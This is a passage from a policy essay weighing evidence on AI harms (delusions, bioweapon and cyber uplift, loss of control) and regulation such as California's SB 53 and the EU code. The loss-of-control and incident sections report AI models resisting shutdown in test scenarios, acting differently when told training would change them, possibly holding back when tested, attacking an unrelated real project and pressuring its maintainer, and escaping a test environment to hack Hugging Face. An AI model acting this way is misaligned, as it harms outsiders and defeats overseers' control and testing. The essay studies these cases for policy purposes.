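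Chat logs record what the chatbot wrote, which a person in crisis may not remember accurately. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on the logs of 19 people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The remaining logs can show how such conversations develop, but not how often similar ones end harmlessly.

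Trials of how chatbots affect users' wellbeing have been short. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different chatbot settings and kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. In another 2025 trial, a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression. The *International AI Safety Report* found that a small share of people who use companion chatbots show increasing loneliness and less social contact.

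An ordinary trial could hardly settle whether chatbots cause psychosis. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubled rate, researchers would need to follow about 87,000 people with a chatbot and 87,000 without one for a year. A more practical test would be for a company to give a new version to some users before others. If signs of delusion rose only among users who received a more agreeable version, that would be far better evidence than several thousand more personal accounts.

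### Help with biological weapons

For biological weapons, researchers have already run the kind of experiment that is missing for delusions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

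Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not detect a modest effect. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. This counts against a fivefold increase, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) gives as an example of the smallest effect that safety trials should be designed to detect. The people with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

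Computer-based tests gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 novices work on hard biology problems, some with AI and some without. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat specialists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

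Many biologists explain the gap by *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a new analysis of the laboratory trial, cast doubt on part of this explanation. The original analysis had found that in one of the tasks, 56 people with AI requested the right materials and only 12 finished, which suggested that most of them failed at the practical work. But participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

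The AI models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Better models could therefore remove part of the barrier, as *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues. But the analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues covers one task, and people who get better advice may still fail at the next one. Nobody will know how much the newer models help until someone repeats the trial with them.

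Experts' predictions are a poor substitute for experiments. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the result of a wet lab trial before it was known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%.

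Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once the forecasters knew the trial's result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. An increase of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of a $1 trillion loss adds $4 billion a year to the expected loss, which suggests how much a safeguard could cost and still be worthwhile. This estimate is very rough because the middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%.

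Companies have tested newer models, but mostly through planning exercises rather than lab work. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection had novices plan how to reconstruct a virus, with help from either its Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small and its results were not statistically significant, yet concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A trial this small can't support that conclusion. Comparing two AI models also doesn't show how much either adds to an internet search.

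Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is less reassuring about people who already have skills and money. It thinks that without safeguards Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In an outside review of the same decision about the next version, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. A laboratory trial with experienced biologists would be more informative than another trial with novices, but harder to run.

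There is also some evidence from actual use. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, including work on bird flu. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said that nobody could tell from the cases whether any of the work belonged to a weapons programme (quoted in Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Some of the scientists had got around blocks on access from their country, but they may have just wanted the best tool for ordinary research.

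### Cyberattacks

Opinion on AI and cyberattacks changed much faster. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group probably backed by a state had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign. Some security researchers were sceptical because the company had published little that others could check. Three months later, the *International AI Safety Report* found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

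Evidence of real attacks grew during 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. A criminal group broke into a software company and used its access to take data belonging to about 200 of that company's customers. Microsoft's own report on one of the espionage group's methods, published in July, provides some outside support.

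Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

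Tests of AI models improved at the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can break into them. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

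These networks are easier to attack than a well-defended company's, because AISI doesn't include defenders who react to an attack. A setup error in the December test also gave the models more initial access than intended. Still, another tester, Irregular, found a similar improvement on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the top category.

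AISI has also revised its estimate of how fast models' hacking abilities are growing. It measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the tasks would become about six times as long at the newer rate, compared with about three times at the older one.

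There is no longer serious doubt that AI helps people carry out harmful cyberattacks. It is much less clear how much harm AI adds, because the same criminals were breaking into companies before they had it. Anthropic estimates the difference AI makes to the speed, scale and depth of attacks, but it has no comparison group and says it chose its cases because they were notable. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year. That figure leaves out everyone who used another company's model or ran an open one themselves, and the NCSC says many attackers use cheap open models.

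Investigators could measure AI's contribution if they recorded signs of its use in every serious breach. They could then compare similar attacks with and without AI by how long the attackers took, how many victims they reached and how much those victims lost.

### Loss of control

Most of the evidence on loss of control comes from experiments in which researchers try to provoke an AI system into deceiving people or resisting them. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 such studies and rated the danger "weakly plausible". The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, which seven of the studies tested. Only two tested whether AI systems can copy themselves without help, and their results conflicted.

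Critics of these experiments mostly accept that the models behaved as reported but disagree about why. In one study, researchers placed 16 models in invented scenarios where they faced being shut down or replaced. Models took harmful steps to prevent this, but the scenarios left them no other way to keep pursuing their goals. In another study, a model behaved differently when told that training would change its preferences, and did so much less when the researchers removed that information. Both results could come from a model protecting itself or from one playing the role the researchers wrote for it.

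The grades depend on how strict the graders are. A stricter reading would have rated the evidence for almost every property in the review "speculative" or lower, while a more generous one would have rated the evidence on deception "highly plausible". The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and it found that the evidence leaned against their having *situational awareness*, which includes the ability to recognise when they are being tested. By February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* had concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. It also judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control.

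Incidents have since occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2026, during a routine AISI cyber test, an AI agent based on Claude Mythos 5 made an unauthorised attack on a real software project unconnected with the test and tried to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI, which had left the internet connection on and the model's cyber safeguards off, said that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In a separate incident, OpenAI's models exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

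The model in the AISI incident may have thought everything was part of the exercise. The institute tested this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the model may not have believed what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know whether they would behave as well outside a test.

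Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Uuk and colleagues define it as a developer's inability to reliably predict or steer a system, and the agent's attack on a stranger's project fits that definition. But they are most concerned with systems that seek power and resist correction, and the incident is not evidence of that. Much stronger evidence would be a model attacking someone during ordinary office work, with its safeguards on, and then trying to stop its operators from shutting it down. The case for worry would be weaker if models stopped attacking whenever they had good reason to believe the victim was real. To test this, researchers need a better way to tell what a model believes is real.

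### Why AI is harder to study than radio waves

Researchers have no agreed unit of exposure to AI, so they can't check whether more exposure does more harm. That was a central question in the argument about the rat studies, and radio waves do have a unit of exposure. Any properly equipped laboratory can expose rats to 4 W/kg and know that it has repeated the dose used elsewhere. Counting hours of AI use would treat ten hours of help with a spreadsheet the same as ten hours of being told that one is a prophet. The amount of text may be no better as a measure. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that people who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task the researchers analysed this way.

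Vaccaro and colleagues find that companies use different tasks, scoring and reporting to measure how much AI helps with dangerous activities, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies since 2023 that used human participants to measure how much AI helps with dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Their results range from no significant help to a fourfold improvement, and two of the laboratory studies had only 8 and 10 participants.

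AI models also go out of date much faster than the phone signals in the rat study did. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, reports that companies released four new leading models during the biology trial. The trial ended in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and the analysis of what had gone wrong followed in November. By then the models that had given the bad advice were more than a year old.

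An AI model may answer differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise in studies of tumours in rats. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises this problem for Claude Opus 4.6, which appeared to give people less help with biology than expected. The model may have been less useful, or it may have recognised the trial and held back. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence when the model can recognise tests.

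Much of the best data also belongs to the companies. Only OpenAI can count how many of its users show signs of psychosis, and only Anthropic could find the five biology cases. Researchers studying radio waves from mobile phones had a smaller version of this problem, since phone companies held the call records. In the COSMOS study, they obtained some of those records with participants' consent and used them to check what participants said about their own phone use. Researchers could ask chatbot users for the same permission.

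### Where AI evidence is better

AI systems can leave an exact record, which is a great advantage for research. A chatbot's log contains every word, and an AI agent's log can show each step it took, whereas people in the Interphone study had to remember how much they had used their mobile phones years earlier. After the July incident, the institute could also run the same scenario again with a single fact changed, which researchers cannot do with a patient's brain tumour.

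Many tests are also cheap to repeat. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, a small fraction of what the American rodent studies cost, and METR thinks similar trials could be run twice a year. Automated tests cost far less. Researchers can give the same questions to every new model the day it is released, and they are starting to do this for mental health. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests chatbots for behaviour linked to delusions, argues that such tests should use long conversations like those of vulnerable people, because collections of ordinary chats miss the problem.

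Cheap tests are useful only if they predict what happens when people use the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a new model's test scores to estimate how much it would help someone do harm, and running a full human trial only when the estimate is high. In 2025 that method would have given a false alarm about novices in the laboratory, where the large advantage seen in on-screen tasks almost disappeared. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, also find that many biology questions no longer provide useful information about the newest models, although some of the hardest still do.

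Logs and repeated tests work best for harms that happen quickly, such as a break-in or a dangerous answer, and are much less useful for harms that build up slowly. If years of chatbot use made depression slightly more common, researchers would have to follow large groups of people for years to detect it, as they did with phones. By the time they had a result, the chatbots those people started with would be long out of use.

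## Should AI rules wait for better evidence?

Governments have to decide what to do while the research is under way. Some people want them to wait until harm appears and then act fast. Others want rules now because they think the evidence will always lag behind the danger. A third group would start with rules that make companies produce evidence.

### The case for waiting

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), prof serious, a chartered engineer who blogs under that name, argues against rules based on speculative harms. A widely publicized fear can become a fixed constraint before anyone knows how large the harm is or how it would happen. The rule may then restrict the experiments that would test the fear, which prolongs the uncertainty used to justify the rule. Developers also build their systems around early rules, and those designs can outlast the reason for the rules. Early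 rules also make it harder for newcomers to raise money and experiment, which benefits established companies.

The engineer still wants governments to act. The essay proposes an observatory that would have access to companies' data, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and take its findings directly to bodies that can quickly restrict a use of AI or order changes. Those bodies could act on evidence from tests and near misses before anyone is hurt.

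But this kind of waiting requires a good deal of legislation. Few companies will voluntarily report near misses to an observatory, and an agency can't restrict a product quickly unless legislators have already given it the power. The FCC had both the power and an open inquiry, and still took more than six years to decide against any changes. The worry about experiments is also a much stronger argument against a ban than against a duty to report results. The case for waiting is therefore a good argument against early restrictions, but it leaves room for other early rules.

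### The case for acting early

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that relies on existing evidence will neglect some harms because that evidence is skewed, partly because some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, but chatbots trained not to do this still describe groups differently in subtler ways. Researchers also study what they know, so Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender and may miss the effects of caste or religious conflict in India.

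A new kind of disaster leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if one flight in ten ended in disaster, nine safe flights in a row would happen 39% of the time.

This argument can support almost any fear. If missing evidence of a harm only shows that researchers are biased, no reassuring study could ever count against it. A harm that is hard to measure may also be small. Casper and colleagues cite a review of 100 influential AI papers, which found that the papers stressed performance far more than users' rights. That finding shows what researchers value, but it doesn't show that their results are wrong.

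Casper and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by asking for less than their argument might suggest. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, since the rule exists to improve understanding.

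### Rules that produce evidence

In 2024, 17 researchers seemed to take the other side of this debate in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, where they asked for strong evidence before governments made large commitments. Casper and colleagues complained that the article's four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague to act on. In July 2025 the same 17 and three others published a more concrete plan, this time with a list of business interests. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm after release, and protect outside researchers.

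People can support this plan without agreeing about the danger. Arvind Narayanan, one of the 20, has written that it makes no sense to estimate the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended a similar approach and called it "trust but verify".

The 20 researchers' plan is close to what Casper and colleagues want. Both groups would start with testing, disclosure and incident reports, and both accept that restrictions need stronger evidence than paperwork does. Even the engineer who wants to wait asks for incident reports and access to data. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis. The 20 researchers put more weight on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative, and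 they are quicker to suspect that calls for evidence are a delaying tactic.

The serious objection to this plan is that regulators may not act on the evidence they get. The US government spent $30 million on rodent studies of phone radiation, and the FCC left its exposure limits unchanged without adequately explaining why. Whether AI disclosure leads to more action depends on how legislators write the disclosure duties.

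### Fifteen goals

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for governments that want better evidence. In February 2025 they graded Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US on each. The last column below applies the same goals to California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026.

| Goal | Fully met in February 2025 by | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Government AI institute | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | No |
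| 2. Registration of advanced models | China, EU, South Korea | No |
| 3. Basic facts about each model, including its size and intended uses | EU | Partly |
| 4. Internal risk assessments | Brazil, EU, South Korea | Yes |
| 5. Independent risk assessments | None | No |
| 6. Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | Yes |
| 7. Monitoring reports after release | EU | No |
| 8. Description of security measures | EU | Yes |
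| 9. Records of computing power | None | No |
| 10. Description of shutdown procedures | Brazil | No |
| 11. Documents open to the public, and in full to officials | None | Partly |
| 12. Courts may compare a developer's documents with its rivals' | None | No |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | China | No |
| 14. Protection for whistleblowers | China, EU | Partly |
| 15. Incident reporting | Brazil, EU | Partly |

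The EU fully met nine goals, and nobody else met more than three. Some of the grades were generous. Brazil earned its three for a bill that only its Senate had passed, and Canada received partial credit for a proposed law that had lapsed in January 2025.

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. In the United States, most of the change has come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans, although the federal government has opposed state laws and preferred self-regulation. Companies have begun to adopt a voluntary safety framework laid out by President Trump, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident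 notices*.

### Who must report what

The EU's main tool is a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that don't sign must show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers roughly the same ground as SB 53:

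| | SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Signatories with a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| When a model is released | A public report, with summaries of risk assessments from large developers | A detailed report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission |
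| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Outside testing | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

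A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of about $300 million in Europe, but it would have to commit 300 violations to owe as much in California. The European Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026, so neither system has a long record of enforcement.

Through *registration*, a government learns that a powerful model exists. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the computing threshold, which can happen during training. SB 53 has no equivalent. Casper and colleagues admit that computing power is a crude sign of danger, but they point out that a mistake here only means a harmless company has to fill in some extra forms.

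*Publication of safety tests* lets outsiders check them. Under SB 53, a large developer must also publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The office keeps these summaries confidential.

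The summaries show only what a company chose to test and how it interpreted the results. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Someone reading a short summary might never notice such a change.

### The hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

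The gap comes from the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". SB 53 lists four kinds:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
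- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The law is meant to provide early warning, but the first three apply only after harm has occurred. Only the last can cover a near miss, and its two conditions give a company plenty of room to argue that an event doesn't count.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was broader. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that AI rules had to rest on empirical evidence. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have required incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly outside audit. It also counted events that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe as incidents, including a model acting on its own, so it might well have covered the July hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, made a similar point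 to Pho's readers, saying Newsom should have kept the original.

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. The company's proposed definition covers conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so it might not cover an AI agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files.

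A much broader definition could produce so many separate reports that regulators miss the serious incidents. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. California could require prompt reports of attacks on outsiders and a quarterly count of everything else.

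American pilots send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw. It would be harder to offer AI companies the same deal, because a company can profit from taking the risk.

The EU's rules might have covered the hack, because the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies to cyberattacks. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that an internal test falls under that exemption, although the code is supposed to apply throughout a model's life.

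California has since used other powers. Its attorney general opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI by early October, and sued on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Newsom also ordered state agencies to draw up safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026).

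Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the official reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count. The first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Reports under the EU code are confidential too.

### Whistleblowers, researchers and independent measurement

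Employees may know about a danger that their company hasn't reported. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who warn officials or managers of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

It protects few people, however, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct and so may not cover a report about a dangerous but legal experiment. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow wording to late amendments.

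Outside researchers can find problems that no employee has looked for. They often have to *jailbreak* a model, which means getting it to ignore its safeguards, to learn what it would do for a determined criminal. Most companies' terms of service forbid this, so a researcher may lose her account or face a lawsuit. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates called for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules and disclose problems responsibly. Signatories of the EU code promise independent evaluators similar protection and free access to some models. SB 53 gives outside researchers no right of access.

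Someone also has to measure harm the same way across companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 AI companies in 2024, found that they disclosed least about how people use their models after release. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Such a system would make it possible to compare a rise in reported delusions at one company with the trend at its rivals. Without it, a company may appear to cause the most harm because it looks hardest for it.

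SB 53 lacks that kind of check. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, supports the law but agrees that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. Qualified people are scarce, and both government and AI companies want them. One contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined California's emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic.

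### Does disclosure cost little?

Casper and colleagues argue that their 15 goals would burden companies far less than restrictions would, and that the leading developers have already promised to do many of the same things. They are right that paperwork is a lighter burden than restrictions. SB 53 also spares smaller companies most of its duties and lets companies redact documents to protect trade secrets and security, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full versions for five years.

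The legal risk may be larger, because plaintiffs can use a company's internal documents against it, as happened to Meta. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, which is one reason they want documentation to be compulsory. Such a rule has to be worded carefully, because a duty to submit "any assessment" requires nothing of a company that makes none.

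Companies also fear that what they report now will lead to restrictions later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence is supposed to work. Their answer is fair as long as the information is representative. A list of alarming incidents that doesn't include total use could mislead legislators, just as personal accounts of phone radiation can.

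Even a low-cost disclosure duty is justified only if somebody learns from it. In the earlier example, with a 30% chance that the harm was real, a study certain to settle the question was worth 6.3 over ten years. A disclosure duty with only a 10% chance of settling it would be worth 0.63, so it would have to cost less than about 6% of what the full rule costs. A duty would fail that test if nobody had the time or skill to read the reports it produced.

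### When disclosure replaces action

Disclosure is popular partly because it doesn't commit anyone to a restriction. AEI, a conservative think tank, calls it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That description doesn't fit the law very well, because the law is mainly about catastrophes that have never happened. The law is easier to accept because it requires so little of companies.

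Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law, SB 53, provides "disclosure of intentions" where it should require proof that safety measures work. A large developer must follow its published framework and can be fined if it doesn't. But the developer writes the framework itself and can replace any promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to Constantin, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the July hack. Those changes may well make the rules stricter, but SB 53 would also allow weaker ones.

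One remedy is to decide in advance how to respond to a finding. Under an *if-then commitment*, a company or government agrees that certain safeguards must be in place if a model shows a certain ability. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, notes that people who disagree about whether the ability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. If it never appears, developers will only have had to plan and test for it. The 20 researchers also recommend linking evidence to responses in this way.

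Transformer would require companies to write and keep such commitments, but argues that it is too early to put particular triggers into law because nobody knows enough about which abilities to test for or how to test for them. That view was reasonable during the debate over SB 1047, but it is less convincing for cyberattacks now that models have broken into real companies. Legislators could already require a developer to stop a test when a model attacks an outsider, and to show that it has fixed the cause before resuming the test.

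For harms that are less well understood, lawmakers could at least require the officials who receive incident reports to respond to them. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must summarise the incident reports each year for the legislature and the governor, but it doesn't have to recommend whether the state should act on them. Requiring officials to publish a reasoned response within, say, 90 days would make it much harder to collect evidence and then ignore it.

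## Who should review the evidence, and how?

Officials rarely have the time or training to weigh all the evidence on a harm, so they rely on experts. The experts' conclusions depend partly on who chose them and what rules they follow. Five regular reviews show how much the rules can vary. IARC classifies suspected causes of cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews its limits on common air pollutants with the help of an outside committee. The other three deal with AI: the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, and a second panel created under the EU's AI Act.

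| | IARC | US air-quality review | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts? | IARC's staff | The head of the EPA | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
| Conflicts of interest | Summary published before the meeting; conflicted experts can't vote | Members file confidential financial reports | Procedures call for openness about interests | Disclosed to the UN; not in its first report | Published; no job with an AI provider |
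| Is the method fixed in advance? | Yes, for all reviews | Yes, in a plan for each review | General principles only | Not published by July 2026 | Rules of procedure must be public |
| Dissent | Summary of other views, optional | Members' own comments attached | Footnote or appendix | No individual views in its first report | Alerts need a simple majority |
| How often? | No fixed date | Every five years by law | About once a year | Once a year | Whenever members see a need |
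| Must anyone respond? | No | Yes, the EPA | No | No | No, but an alert lets the Commission act |

### How IARC reaches a verdict

IARC (2019) sets out its procedure in a preamble that applies to every volume. Its staff choose a working group of scientists, most of whom have published on the suspected agent or on how to study it. Candidates first declare their jobs, consulting, research funding, pay as expert witnesses and public statements on the subject. IARC publishes the names and a summary of these interests about two months before the meeting, so outsiders can point out anything missing. A scientist with essential knowledge but a conflict of interest may attend as an "invited specialist", who joins the discussion but can't write about the cancer evidence or help reach the verdict.

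IARC wants experts on the subject in its working groups, so some members have to assess their own papers. It asks someone unconnected with each study to lead the discussion of it. The American Chemistry Council (2018), the chemical industry's trade association, wanted IARC to consider experts from all sectors for these groups, subject to strict rules on conflicts of interest, and to adopt formal systematic review. IARC's 2019 preamble applies the principles of systematic review but still bars anyone with a conflict of interest from taking part in the verdict. That seems the right compromise, since a company scientist can explain what she knows without voting.

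Subgroups separately grade the evidence from people, from animals and on *mechanisms*, meaning how the agent might cause cancer. The full group then combines the grades:

- **Group 1, carcinogenic:** sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong evidence that the agent acts like a known carcinogen in exposed people.
- **Group 2A, probably carcinogenic:** generally two of the following three: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that the agent acts like a known carcinogen. At least one must come from exposed people or human cells.
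- **Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic:** generally only one of those three.
- **Group 3, not classifiable:** generally everything else.

In June 2026 a working group applied these rules to butyl benzyl phthalate, a chemical that softens plastic. It found sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence on mechanisms, but inadequate evidence in people (IARC, 2026). The chemical met two of the three criteria, but the group classified it as 2B. Under the rules, this means the evidence on mechanisms did not come from people or human cells.

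The 2011 group found limited evidence in both people and animals, so it classified radio waves as Group 2B. A new group could move the classification either way. Two independent studies of one species can count as "sufficient" evidence in animals. If the new group accepted both the American and the Italian rat studies, radio waves would therefore move up to Group 2A. If it instead judged the human evidence inadequate because of the newer cohort studies, and still found the animal evidence limited, radio waves would move down to Group 3 unless the evidence on mechanisms was strong.

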